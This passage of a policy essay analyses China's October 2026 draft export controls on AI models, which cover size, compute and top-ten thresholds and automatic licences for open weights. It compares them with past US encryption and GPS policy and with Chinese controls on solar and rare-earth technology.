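By then officials were also considering limits on the models themselves. Reuters reported on 8 July that the commerce ministry had met companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, over the past month to discuss restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models (*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). Two of Reuters' three sources said the talks covered both open and closed models. One said officials had also discussed making any leak or theft of AI technology an offence under the national security law, and limiting who could invest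 in AI startups. The sources were anonymous, and neither the ministries nor the companies commented. Reuters could not establish whether any limits would take effect.

Two of the sources said Chinese officials were deeply worried that Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos against China. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, has said China needs its own Mythos. Officials who share this worry might welcome an open model if they want every Chinese company to have good defensive tools, but would keep a Chinese Mythos private if they hope to use it against foreign computers.

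Reuters looked for clues to the possible rules in a roundtable that a division of China's highest court had convened in May. The legal experts at the roundtable proposed three levels of control. Developers of basic open-source tools would only have to file a notice, more advanced technology would face a security review, and the most sensitive frontier models would stay unpublished or inside China. The rules the ministries proposed in October were much milder.

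### Xi's speech and the new organisation

On 17 July, nine days after the Reuters report, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster disagrees with observers who thought this settled the matter, because openness was only the first of four views on AI that Xi presented. The second was to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability", and Xi closed by asking for better measures against loss of control.

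Webster traces the phrase "open source and openness" to China's 2017 national AI plan, which predates today's language models. Chinese leaders have long insisted on pursuing development and security together, and a key regulation on generative AI requires "equal emphasis" on both, but that formula does not establish which takes priority when they conflict. In August Webster concluded that Beijing was embracing open models but had not yet decided how to balance openness against control.

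Alibaba's later actions fit this cautious reading. Two days after the speech, it promised to release its next flagship model openly. It did so, but kept the following one closed. If the speech was an instruction to publish, Alibaba followed it for only one model.

China is also building up the World AI Cooperation Organization. In October its commerce ministry promised easier terms for technology exports between the organization's members, if the exports serve training, technology sharing or joint rule-making. The promise gives members nothing extra when Chinese companies publish their models' weights, because anyone can download those. It would become more valuable if China closed more of its models.

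### What Announcement 48 covers

On 16 October the ministries of commerce and of science and technology published Announcement 48, a draft revision of China's catalogue of controlled technologies. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the catalogue has two parts. One lists technologies that nobody may export. The other, which is much longer, lists technologies whose export is restricted, and other laws set out how those exports are reviewed.

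The draft would add 40 technologies, according to the commerce ministry's announcement (商务部, 2026). Of these, 23 are in AI, five in biomedicine and 12 in solar power. A ministry spokesperson said in an interview that 14 of the 40 would be prohibited and 26 restricted (央视新闻, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*, 2026). The table gives the main AI entries, as described by 荣 and 华尔街见闻 (*两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术*, 2026).

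| Class | AI technologies in it | What an exporter must do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | AI that writes and mutates malicious code; models trained on China's "core data"; high-performance agents made mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Not export it |
| Restricted | AI that helps find software flaws; models trained on "important data"; the core technology of the largest or most capable models; advanced agents; designs for AI chips; technology for clusters of 10,000 or more AI chips | Get a licence, which is automatic in some cases |
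| Free | Most other AI technology, and anything already public | Nothing |

Chinese data law has two categories for information that matters to national security, "important data" and the more sensitive "core data". Exporting a model trained on core data would be illegal regardless of the model's size.

The entries on agents would restrict planning technology that could break a job into at least 20 steps with 80% accuracy and complete 90% of them. They would also restrict technology that coordinates 60 or more agents at once, or lets an agent choose reliably among 200 outside tools, if it met certain performance targets.

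One part of the announcement took effect immediately. Until the final catalogue is in force, companies must register with the commerce ministry before they export any listed technology, though the announcement does not require them to wait for permission. The registration requirement applies when they transfer ownership abroad, license a technology for use abroad, or come under foreign control, and the ministry can add other cases. Companies must judge for themselves whether a technology is on the list.

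The registration form seems designed for ordinary contracts. A company uses it to state who the recipient is, which country the technology is going to, what it is for and how much the deal is worth. A company that posts weights on Hugging Face has no particular recipient or country to name, and usually no price. Officials learn from the form that a model is coming, but its main items do not include the results of any hacking or biology tests.

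### Three tests for a restricted model

The core technology of a large model would be restricted if it met any one of these conditions, according to 荣:

- its training took at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, or weights
- its ability is among the ten best in the world

These numbers are almost certainly in the draft's annex, though reports disagreed about this and the ministries may change them. On the day of the announcement, Saillofest wrote in *Pékin prépare un contrôle inédit sur l’exportation de ses modèles d’IA* (2026) that the draft left the threshold to the final version, and gave Bloomberg's figures of 2 trillion parameters or a top-ten place only in a note. But the announcement's main text has no thresholds for any technology and refers readers to an annex. 财新's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) also gives 2 trillion parameters.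 *中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), by 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, lists all three conditions.

The computing threshold is the same as in Biden's AI Diffusion Rule. The test based on size will probably affect more Chinese models, because of how they work. Researchers often estimate the computing used in training as

6 × (weights used for each token) × (training tokens)

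A mixture-of-experts model can therefore be enormous without needing 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The models in this table are invented.

| Model | Total weights | Weights used per token | Training tokens | Operations | Condition met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 trillion | 50 billion | 30 trillion | 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> | Size |
| B | 1 trillion | 500 billion | 40 trillion | 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Computing |
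| C | 1.6 trillion | 50 billion | 30 trillion | 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> | None, unless it ranks in the top ten |

Model A is restricted even though it used less than a tenth of the computing threshold. A developer could avoid the size condition by making its model slightly smaller, as with Model C, and a company short of chips would rarely reach the computing threshold. Only the ranking condition is hard to avoid, because a company would have to make its model worse.

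### What the exceptions leave free

The maker of a restricted model does not have to keep it in China. The commerce ministry's spokesperson explained that how the model is treated depends on how foreigners get it.

| What a company does with a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells access through an API, a website, an app or online software | Outside the rules |
| Puts a lightweight version on users' own devices | Outside the rules |
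| Publishes it as open source | Automatic licence |
| Runs it on the company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence available |
| Installs it on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence |
| Shares technology that is already public | Outside the rules |

The ministry said companies with an automatic licence would "basically" be able to export as soon as they filed, as the state news agency Xinhua reported in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026). Automatic licences would also cover chips that Chinese companies have made abroad, joint research that uses foreign resources, and work on international standards.

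In the United States, Lutnick's June letter treated access to a hosted model as an export, whereas Beijing has said that such access is not one. American law leaves open whether officials can stop a company from publishing its weights. The Chinese draft would give officials that power by requiring a company to get a licence before publishing, even if they approved every application.

Like the American rules, the draft makes it easier to give a model to everyone than to one foreign customer. A Chinese company could post a restricted model online with an automatic licence, but would need an ordinary licence to install the same model at a bank in Jakarta. This difference fits the ministry's stated aim of promoting open source, but makes little sense as a way of keeping the technology from rivals.

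The exception for APIs also limits how much of a lead the rules could protect, because others could still distil a model through its API. A Chinese company that took the lead could sell access to its best model worldwide without a licence, so keeping the model closed would involve the least paperwork. The difference is too small to affect many decisions as long as the automatic licence is granted automatically in practice.

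### How the tests apply to current models

荣 applied the draft to several models in October. The last two rows of the table apply it to models released since then.

| Model | Total weights | Condition met | Effect of the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | More than 2 trillion | Size | None, because the weights are already public |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | Top-ten rank | None, because the weights are already public |
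| ERNIE 5.0 | More than 2 trillion | Size | Licence needed to move it abroad, but not to sell access |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | Size | Registration before release; an automatic licence if released under the final rules |
| Qwen4-Max | 2.4 trillion | Size | Same as ERNIE 5.0 |

The rules would restrict how the search company Baidu exports ERNIE 5.0, because the model is closed and so does not qualify for the exemption for public technology. Baidu could still serve foreign customers from China, and could probably get an automatic licence to run the model in its own data centre abroad. A customer that wanted to run the model on its own machines would have to wait while Baidu applied for a licence, which officials might refuse.

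The exemption for DeepSeek V4 Pro covers only what DeepSeek has already published. A successor with new weights would need its own licence, and so would a stronger, unpublished version of the same model.

### A test based on rank

The top-ten condition, which DIGITIMES highlights in the headline of *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026), makes a model's legal status depend on its competitors. It is the part of the draft most relevant to what a leading state would do, because official control would expand as China caught up. If Chinese companies went from having three of the ten best models to having seven, the condition would cover seven models instead of three without any change to the rule.

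As with DeepSeek's release levels, a model could leave the restricted class without changing if rivals launched better ones, provided it was below the size and computing thresholds. The ministry promised more generally to take technologies off the list when they are no longer advanced.

This suits a government that wants to protect its most valuable technology better than one worried about harm. The danger a release adds depends on which other open models are available, but a ranking of the world's best models includes closed ones too. The ministry's spokesperson justified the AI controls mainly by citing the danger of attacks on critical infrastructure, defence and government systems. 荣 instead describes the listed technologies as core national assets and says that Chinese policy now puts technological sovereignty first.

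The reported conditions don't depend on how a model ranks against others, so a Chinese company that took the lead would get the same automatic licence to publish its flagship as one that trailed. The draft therefore doesn't commit Beijing to keeping a leading model closed, but it ensures that officials would hear about such a model before its release.

Much would depend on who draws up the ranking. Bloomberg, as cited by Saillofest, says it would be based on tests of performance and security, which leaves a lot of room for judgment. Artificial Analysis's rebuilt index, for example, rates Kimi K3.1 Pro much lower than the old one did. An official who wanted to restrict a model near the boundary, or to leave it alone, could probably find a respectable ranking to support that choice.

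### Protecting openness, or preparing to end it

Yuyuan Tantian argues that the draft protects open release. It points out that the ministry used more words to describe what the rules leave alone than what they control, and that with numerical thresholds, companies don't have to guess what regulators want. Two lawyers who took part in the consultations told the account that officials had kept adjusting the AI entries to match industry developments and accepted many of the companies' suggestions. Work on the draft began in the first half of 2026, so the meetings that Reuters reported in July were probably part of the same process. If officials did discuss limits on open models then, the companies or their allies in government seem to have won the argument.

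The account also reported on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered under the temporary rules and then completed open releases and licensing for overseas use. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) relayed the report in English and noted the account's ties to CCTV. Yuyuan Tantian did not name the models, and it has an obvious interest in showing that the system runs smoothly. Still, the two companies evidently completed the process in less than a week.

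Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro is better evidence, because outsiders can check it. The model is the strongest open model in the world and is well above the size threshold. Moonshot announced it a week after the registration requirement began and published the weights on schedule, so registration, whatever it involved, did not delay the release.

On the other reading, the draft would let officials tighten control without a new law, because they could stop granting the licence automatically. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), another Reuters report, says that the distinction between services and transfers could let Chinese companies keep expanding abroad while Beijing gains more oversight. Yuyuan Tantian's own commentary also supports this reading. It says the system should let regulators identify and cut off individual transfers that threaten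 national security, and describes technology control as a national capability that China needs as it reaches the frontier in more fields.

As Webster notes, Beijing could already stop a release, but the licence would add a routine procedure for doing so. At present, an official who dislikes a release has to learn about it in time and then pressure the company. Under the final catalogue, the company would have to apply to the ministry first, and the official could leave the application unanswered. A company that published without approval would be breaking a specific rule.

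The prohibited list could restrict open models sooner than any change to the automatic licence. Liu Hongmei, one of the two lawyers, told Yuyuan Tantian that companies can apply to export restricted technologies but may not export prohibited ones. The prohibited list includes AI that generates malicious code, and any model that programs well can write some. Officials could apply this entry only to tools made for attacks, or they could read it broadly enough to ban the release of almost any strong coding model, despite what the ministry has said about encouraging open source. Open releases since October suggest that officials read it narrowly, but nobody outside the government knows how it would treat an open model as good at hacking as Mythos.

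Both readings are probably right. The exceptions are too generous and too carefully written for a government that planned to end open release soon. But if Beijing had been sure it would never want to end open release, it would have exempted new open releases altogether, as it did technology that is already public. Requiring a licence and promising to grant it keeps the choice open, which is consistent with Webster's view in August that Beijing had not made up its mind.

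### After the comments closed

The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. According to *因时而变*, a law firm's commentary by 段, 鲁 and colleagues (2024), the previous large revision of the catalogue took about a year. The commerce ministry published the draft of that revision in late 2022 and the final version on 21 December 2023. The final catalogue was milder, with 134 entries compared with 164 in the 2020 version, and officials had narrowed or clarified several of the proposed entries on advanced technology after hearing from industry. That revision is a weak guide to how long this one will take, particularly when AI changes so much in a year, but it shows that comments can matter. In a year's time a threshold of 2 trillion weights might cover many ordinary models, so companies have a good reason to ask for a higher one.

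Companies are also making their own decisions about releasing weights, and some are more restrictive than the draft requires. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max the day after comments closed and kept its weights private, although it could have published them after registering. It had taken part in the July meetings, but it had also kept the weights of most of its earlier flagships private without any export rule. DeepSeek announced on 3 December that it would review the release of weights separately.

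MiniMax's decision is closer to the draft. Its Cyber edition of M4 is only for approved Chinese security institutions, and AI that helps find software flaws is on the restricted list. If MiniMax offered that edition to a foreign company, it would probably have to register the deal now and apply for an ordinary licence later. The public version of M4 is also above the size threshold. When MiniMax comes to publish that version's weights, officials will face a harder case than K3.1 Pro, because MiniMax has reported alarming test results.

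## What states did with other technologies in which they led

Governments have faced similar choices about other technologies in which their countries led. The United States restricted encryption software in the 1990s, then dropped most of the restrictions. It also gave the world a free satellite navigation signal and later made it more accurate. China sells solar panels and batteries worldwide but increasingly restricts the technology for making them.

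### American encryption in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with a secret key can read it. In the early 1990s, American companies dominated the software market, and the US government treated strong encryption as a munition that nobody could export without a licence. Officials wanted intelligence agencies to be able to read foreign messages.

The main rule depended on the length of the key. A key of n bits has 2<sup>n</sup> possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of an eavesdropper who tries them all. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine that tried about 90 billion keys a second and found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. The table shows how long such a machine would take to try every key.

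| Key length | Export rule for ordinary commercial software | Time to try every key |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | Easy to export from 1992 | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | Exportable from 1997 if the company promised to develop a way for officials to recover keys, and from the end of 1998 without that promise | 9 days |
| 128 bits | Usually needed an individual licence until 2000 | About 10<sup>20</sup> years |

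These limits did not keep strong encryption from foreigners. Researchers had published the methods in academic journals, and foreign companies sold strong products of their own. PGP, a free encryption program that the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released in 1991, soon spread abroad. Volunteers in Europe scanned a later version from a printed book, because the export rules did not cover books. American companies had to make a weaker version for export or sell the weak version to everyone, and they complained of losing sales. In October 2000, the US government chose a Belgian design as its new standard cipher.

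Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, also challenged the rules as unconstitutional. He wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, and officials told him he needed a licence. Courts almost never reviewed such decisions, according to FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999), so his best chance was to claim that the government had violated his rights. He won in a lower court in 1996. That December President Clinton moved the licensing of non-military encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department, as the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, later recounted. Bernstein challenged the new rules and won again in August 1997, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

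The appeals court agreed with him on 6 May 1999. Judge Fletcher wrote that the rules required scientists to get a licence before publishing, gave officials "boundless discretion" and lacked adequate procedural safeguards.

Bernstein's case is a weak precedent for AI. The court withdrew the ruling that autumn so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government changed its rules before the rehearing. Judge Fletcher's reasoning was also narrow. She relied on the fact that cryptographers read and write source code to exchange ideas, and she declined to say that all software is speech. Nobody reads a model's trillions of weights that way, so a company that wanted to publish a model would have a weaker case than Bernstein did.

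In January 2000 the US Commerce Department let companies sell encryption of any strength to most foreign customers after a single review. Anyone could post publicly available encryption source code online after sending officials its web address. The automatic licence Beijing now proposes for open AI models would work in much the same way.

Officials had been loosening the limits on encryption exports since 1996, and Bernstein's victory added to the pressure. Foreign competition and lost sales explain this gradual retreat better than one court ruling does. The strictest limits ended more than eight years after Zimmermann released PGP. If a government took as long to abandon a failing control on AI, the control would remain through many generations of models.

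### The GPS signal

The Global Positioning System (GPS) is a set of American military satellites that broadcast signals from which a receiver can work out its position. For years the United States released these signals in tiers. It gave everyone a good civilian signal for free but deliberately made it less accurate, a practice called selective availability. It kept a precise signal for its own forces and a few chosen users.

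The US government stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal at midnight on 1 May 2000. According to the White House's *Press Briefing by Neal Lane* (2000), the typical error fell from about 100 metres to between 10 and 20. In *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, Clinton (2000) said he had promised in 1996 to end the practice by 2006.

The government released a better GPS signal when it did largely because the armed forces had become able to block the signal in a single region. Arthur Money, an assistant secretary of defense, told reporters that the government would not improve the signal until it could deny GPS to an enemy. The final successful test of this ability came in early 2000. Money said that if the United States blocked GPS in the Balkans, people in Berlin or Athens would still have it.

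Degrading the signal was also becoming less useful. Ground stations could already correct much of the error, and the Transportation Department was spending $100 million to $120 million that year on systems that made GPS more accurate. Aviation and some other uses would still need such systems, but Money expected people to build fewer new ones.

The United States gained customers for its companies and made much of the world dependent on its satellites, which cost about $500 million a year to run and modernise. James Baker, who ran the government's ocean and weather agency, said the market for GPS products and services was worth billions and doubled every two or three years. He denied that foreign rivals had influenced the decision to turn off Selective Availability. Aviation Today's *The Real Reason Selective Availability Was Turned Off* (2000) reports that others suspected the aim was "pulling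 the rug out from under those upstart Europeans", who were planning their own system. It also mentions theories that the timing was linked to an international radio conference that month or to Vice President Gore's election campaign. Clinton's 1996 policy had already openly aimed to get more people to use American GPS technology.

In 2007 the US government decided to buy its next generation of GPS satellites without the ability to degrade the civilian signal worldwide. This removed an uncertainty that had worried civilian users, according to the *Selective Availability* page on the government's GPS website. Europe and China built their own systems anyway. Free access had won GPS a huge number of users, but it did not satisfy powerful governments that feared losing the signal in a crisis.

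GPS is a poor precedent for publishing weights, because the United States still controls the satellites and can deny the signal to users in a region. The closest equivalent in AI is free access to a model on its maker's servers. The US government used this kind of control when it made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026, but much more crudely, since users everywhere lost access. It could not have cut off anyone who had downloaded the weights.

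### Rare earths, batteries and solar panels

Chinese companies usually sell their industrial products to anyone, but the Chinese government restricts exports of the most advanced methods for making them.

| Field | Date | Technology that China controls | Finished products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare earths | December 2023 | Exporters may not transfer methods for making some rare-earth magnets; a ban on refining methods already existed | Licences for seven rare earths and some magnets from April 2025 |
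| Battery cathodes | July 2025 | Exporters need a licence for methods of making lithium iron phosphate and related materials | Not part of this change |
| Solar power | October 2026 (draft) | Exporters could not transfer some methods and would need a licence for others | Free to export |

Rare earths are 17 metals used in electric motors, electronics and weapons. China refines about 90% of the world's supply. When it began requiring export licences for some of them in 2025, foreign carmakers ran short within weeks, and the controls became a subject of trade talks with the United States. China had this leverage because few other countries could refine the metals, and its ban on exporting refining technology helps keep that number small.

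The battery controls cover technology for the cathode, one of a battery's two electrodes. The commerce ministry said that the technology was increasingly used in sensitive fields, according to a translation in Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* (2025). CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) interprets the listing as a sign that China is confident it leads the world in these technologies. The ministry proposed the change on 2 January and adopted it on 15 July. At the same pace, the AI rules it proposed in October 2026 would become final in late April 2027.

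China leads the world in solar manufacturing. The China Photovoltaic Industry Association puts the country's share of world manufacturing capacity in 2025 at 95.3% for polysilicon, the raw material of most panels, 96.4% for the wafers cut from it, 90.3% for cells and 76.2% for finished panels. Export controls that China drafted in October would prohibit exports of the technology for making perovskite cells, a newer type that could turn more sunlight into electricity, and of some methods for making thin wafers and polysilicon. Exporting several advanced methods for making silicon cells would require a licence, according to AsiaOne's *China proposes export controls on solar-manufacturing technologies* (2026).

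The ministry justifies the solar controls by citing uses in space, defence and drones. The industry association is more open about the commercial motive. It says some countries make Chinese companies share their core methods when they build factories there, and don't let them own a controlling stake. It wants the controls to protect a lead that took years of investment to build. The draft suggests that this motive matters, because it would restrict the technology for polysilicon plants that produce at least 30,000 tonnes a year per production line. A limit based on factory size makes more sense for protecting an industry than for keeping technology from foreign armies.

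The association says officials usually approve normal applications, but exporting perovskite technology would be illegal. In Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an unnamed solar executive said the aim was to open mature technology fully while guarding advanced technology. This is close to the tiered view of AI, except that foreigners usually have to pay for the mature technology.

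### Whether Beijing will treat AI like solar power

The October draft would restrict solar technology much more tightly than AI. A company that wanted to publish a restricted AI model would get an automatic licence, but the commerce ministry announced nothing similar for solar technology. According to 央视新闻, companies that export, install or upgrade a solar production line would have to apply for a licence if the line used listed technology. They must already register exports of the listed equipment.

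China may have looser rules for sharing AI than for sharing solar technology because it dominates solar power but still trails in AI. If so, Beijing is likely to tighten the AI rules as Chinese companies take the lead. The rules may instead differ because Chinese companies gain foreign users from open AI models but lose business when foreigners learn to make their own solar panels. In that case, Beijing could keep the AI rules loose even after China takes the lead, as long as open models continue to help Chinese companies.

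The draft's treatment of biomedicine fits both explanations. China would ban companies from selling ownership of certain gene therapy platforms but let them license the technology abroad, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). Chinese drug companies signed more than $130 billion of overseas licensing deals in 2025, so the exception protects a large source of income. China also does not dominate the field, with about 30% of the new drugs in development worldwide.

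The timing of the solar controls supports the second explanation. By the end of 2025, China had led the world in solar production for 15 years, but it proposed these controls only as other countries built up their own industries, so taking the lead was evidently not enough to make it act. Reuters had earlier reported, according to AsiaOne, that Beijing was curbing exports of solar technology to India and that further limits could threaten Tesla's plans to expand production in the United States. In AI, the equivalent threat to China would be foreign companies using Chinese models to take business from the companies that made them.

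That could happen quickly, because an open model is both a product and a means of production. Developers who download one can serve any number of customers with it and use it to build their own models, whereas a solar panel can't make another panel. If Beijing regarded weights as a product, like panels, it would let companies publish them, but if it regarded them as manufacturing technology, it would want to keep the best ones at home. Training data and methods are more clearly manufacturing technology, and a government could restrict those while companies continued to publish weights.

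### Comparing the cases with open weights

The cases differ in four ways that affect a government's choice. The last row assumes that the leading country has the best model in the world and publishes it.

| Technology | Can the state take it back? | Do rivals have substitutes? | Does sharing draw users to something the state still holds? | Who bears the misuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong encryption in the 1990s | No | Yes, many | Hardly, though American software companies gain sales | American spies and police, who can read fewer messages |
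| GPS in 2000 | Yes, in a chosen region | Few | Yes, its satellites | American and allied forces |
| Chinese industrial technology | No, but China can withhold new equipment and materials | Few | No, it helps foreigners replace Chinese suppliers | Mainly Chinese manufacturers, who lose sales |
| The best open-weight model | No | Within months, if the lead is short | Partly, through new versions, cloud services and chips | People in many countries |

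No government in these cases knowingly gave away a powerful technology that it could not take back and that its rivals could not get elsewhere. The United States relaxed its controls on encryption after strong foreign products were common, and it improved the civilian GPS signal after learning to block it. China lets companies sell solar panels but guards the newest methods for making them. This pattern is the strongest historical evidence that a state with a long lead in AI would hold back its best models.

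The internet is a partial exception. Researchers working for the US Defense Department published its basic protocols, the rules computers use to exchange data, in the 1970s, and American companies later made huge profits because people around the world used them. But a protocol is worth little until other people adopt it, whereas an advanced AI model is useful to a foreign intelligence agency even if nobody else uses it.

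The longer the lead, the less model weights resemble encryption. If rivals will have an equally good model within three months, a ban on publication would lose the leader foreign users and deny its rivals little, much as the encryption rules did. A leader 18 months ahead is closer to China's position in solar technology, because its rivals have no good substitute and a ban could preserve its advantage for a long time.

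Even with a short lead, a government could control weights more effectively than the United States controlled ciphers. Anyone who understood the published mathematics could write a strong encryption program, but training a frontier model requires an enormous number of chips. A 128-bit cipher also stays useful for decades, so one leak defeats the controls, whereas a model falls behind within months, so even delaying its release has some effect.

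Open weights draw users to other products less reliably than GPS did, because every GPS receiver depends on the satellites, while a downloaded model can run without its maker. If many foreigners used free Chinese models to compete with Chinese companies, the case of open models would start to resemble that of the solar factories Beijing now wants to stop helping.

How quickly policy changes also depends on which agencies bear the harm from misuse. Spies and police had the most to lose from strong encryption, and they resisted its export for years while software companies bore the cost. With GPS, the Defense Department faced the main danger, and the department itself proposed ending the degradation of the civilian signal once it had another way to protect its forces. China's commerce and science ministries wrote the country's draft AI rules after consulting companies, which may help explain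 why the rules treat open release so generously. If someone used a Chinese open model in a serious cyberattack, China's security agencies would have a much stronger claim to decide the policy.
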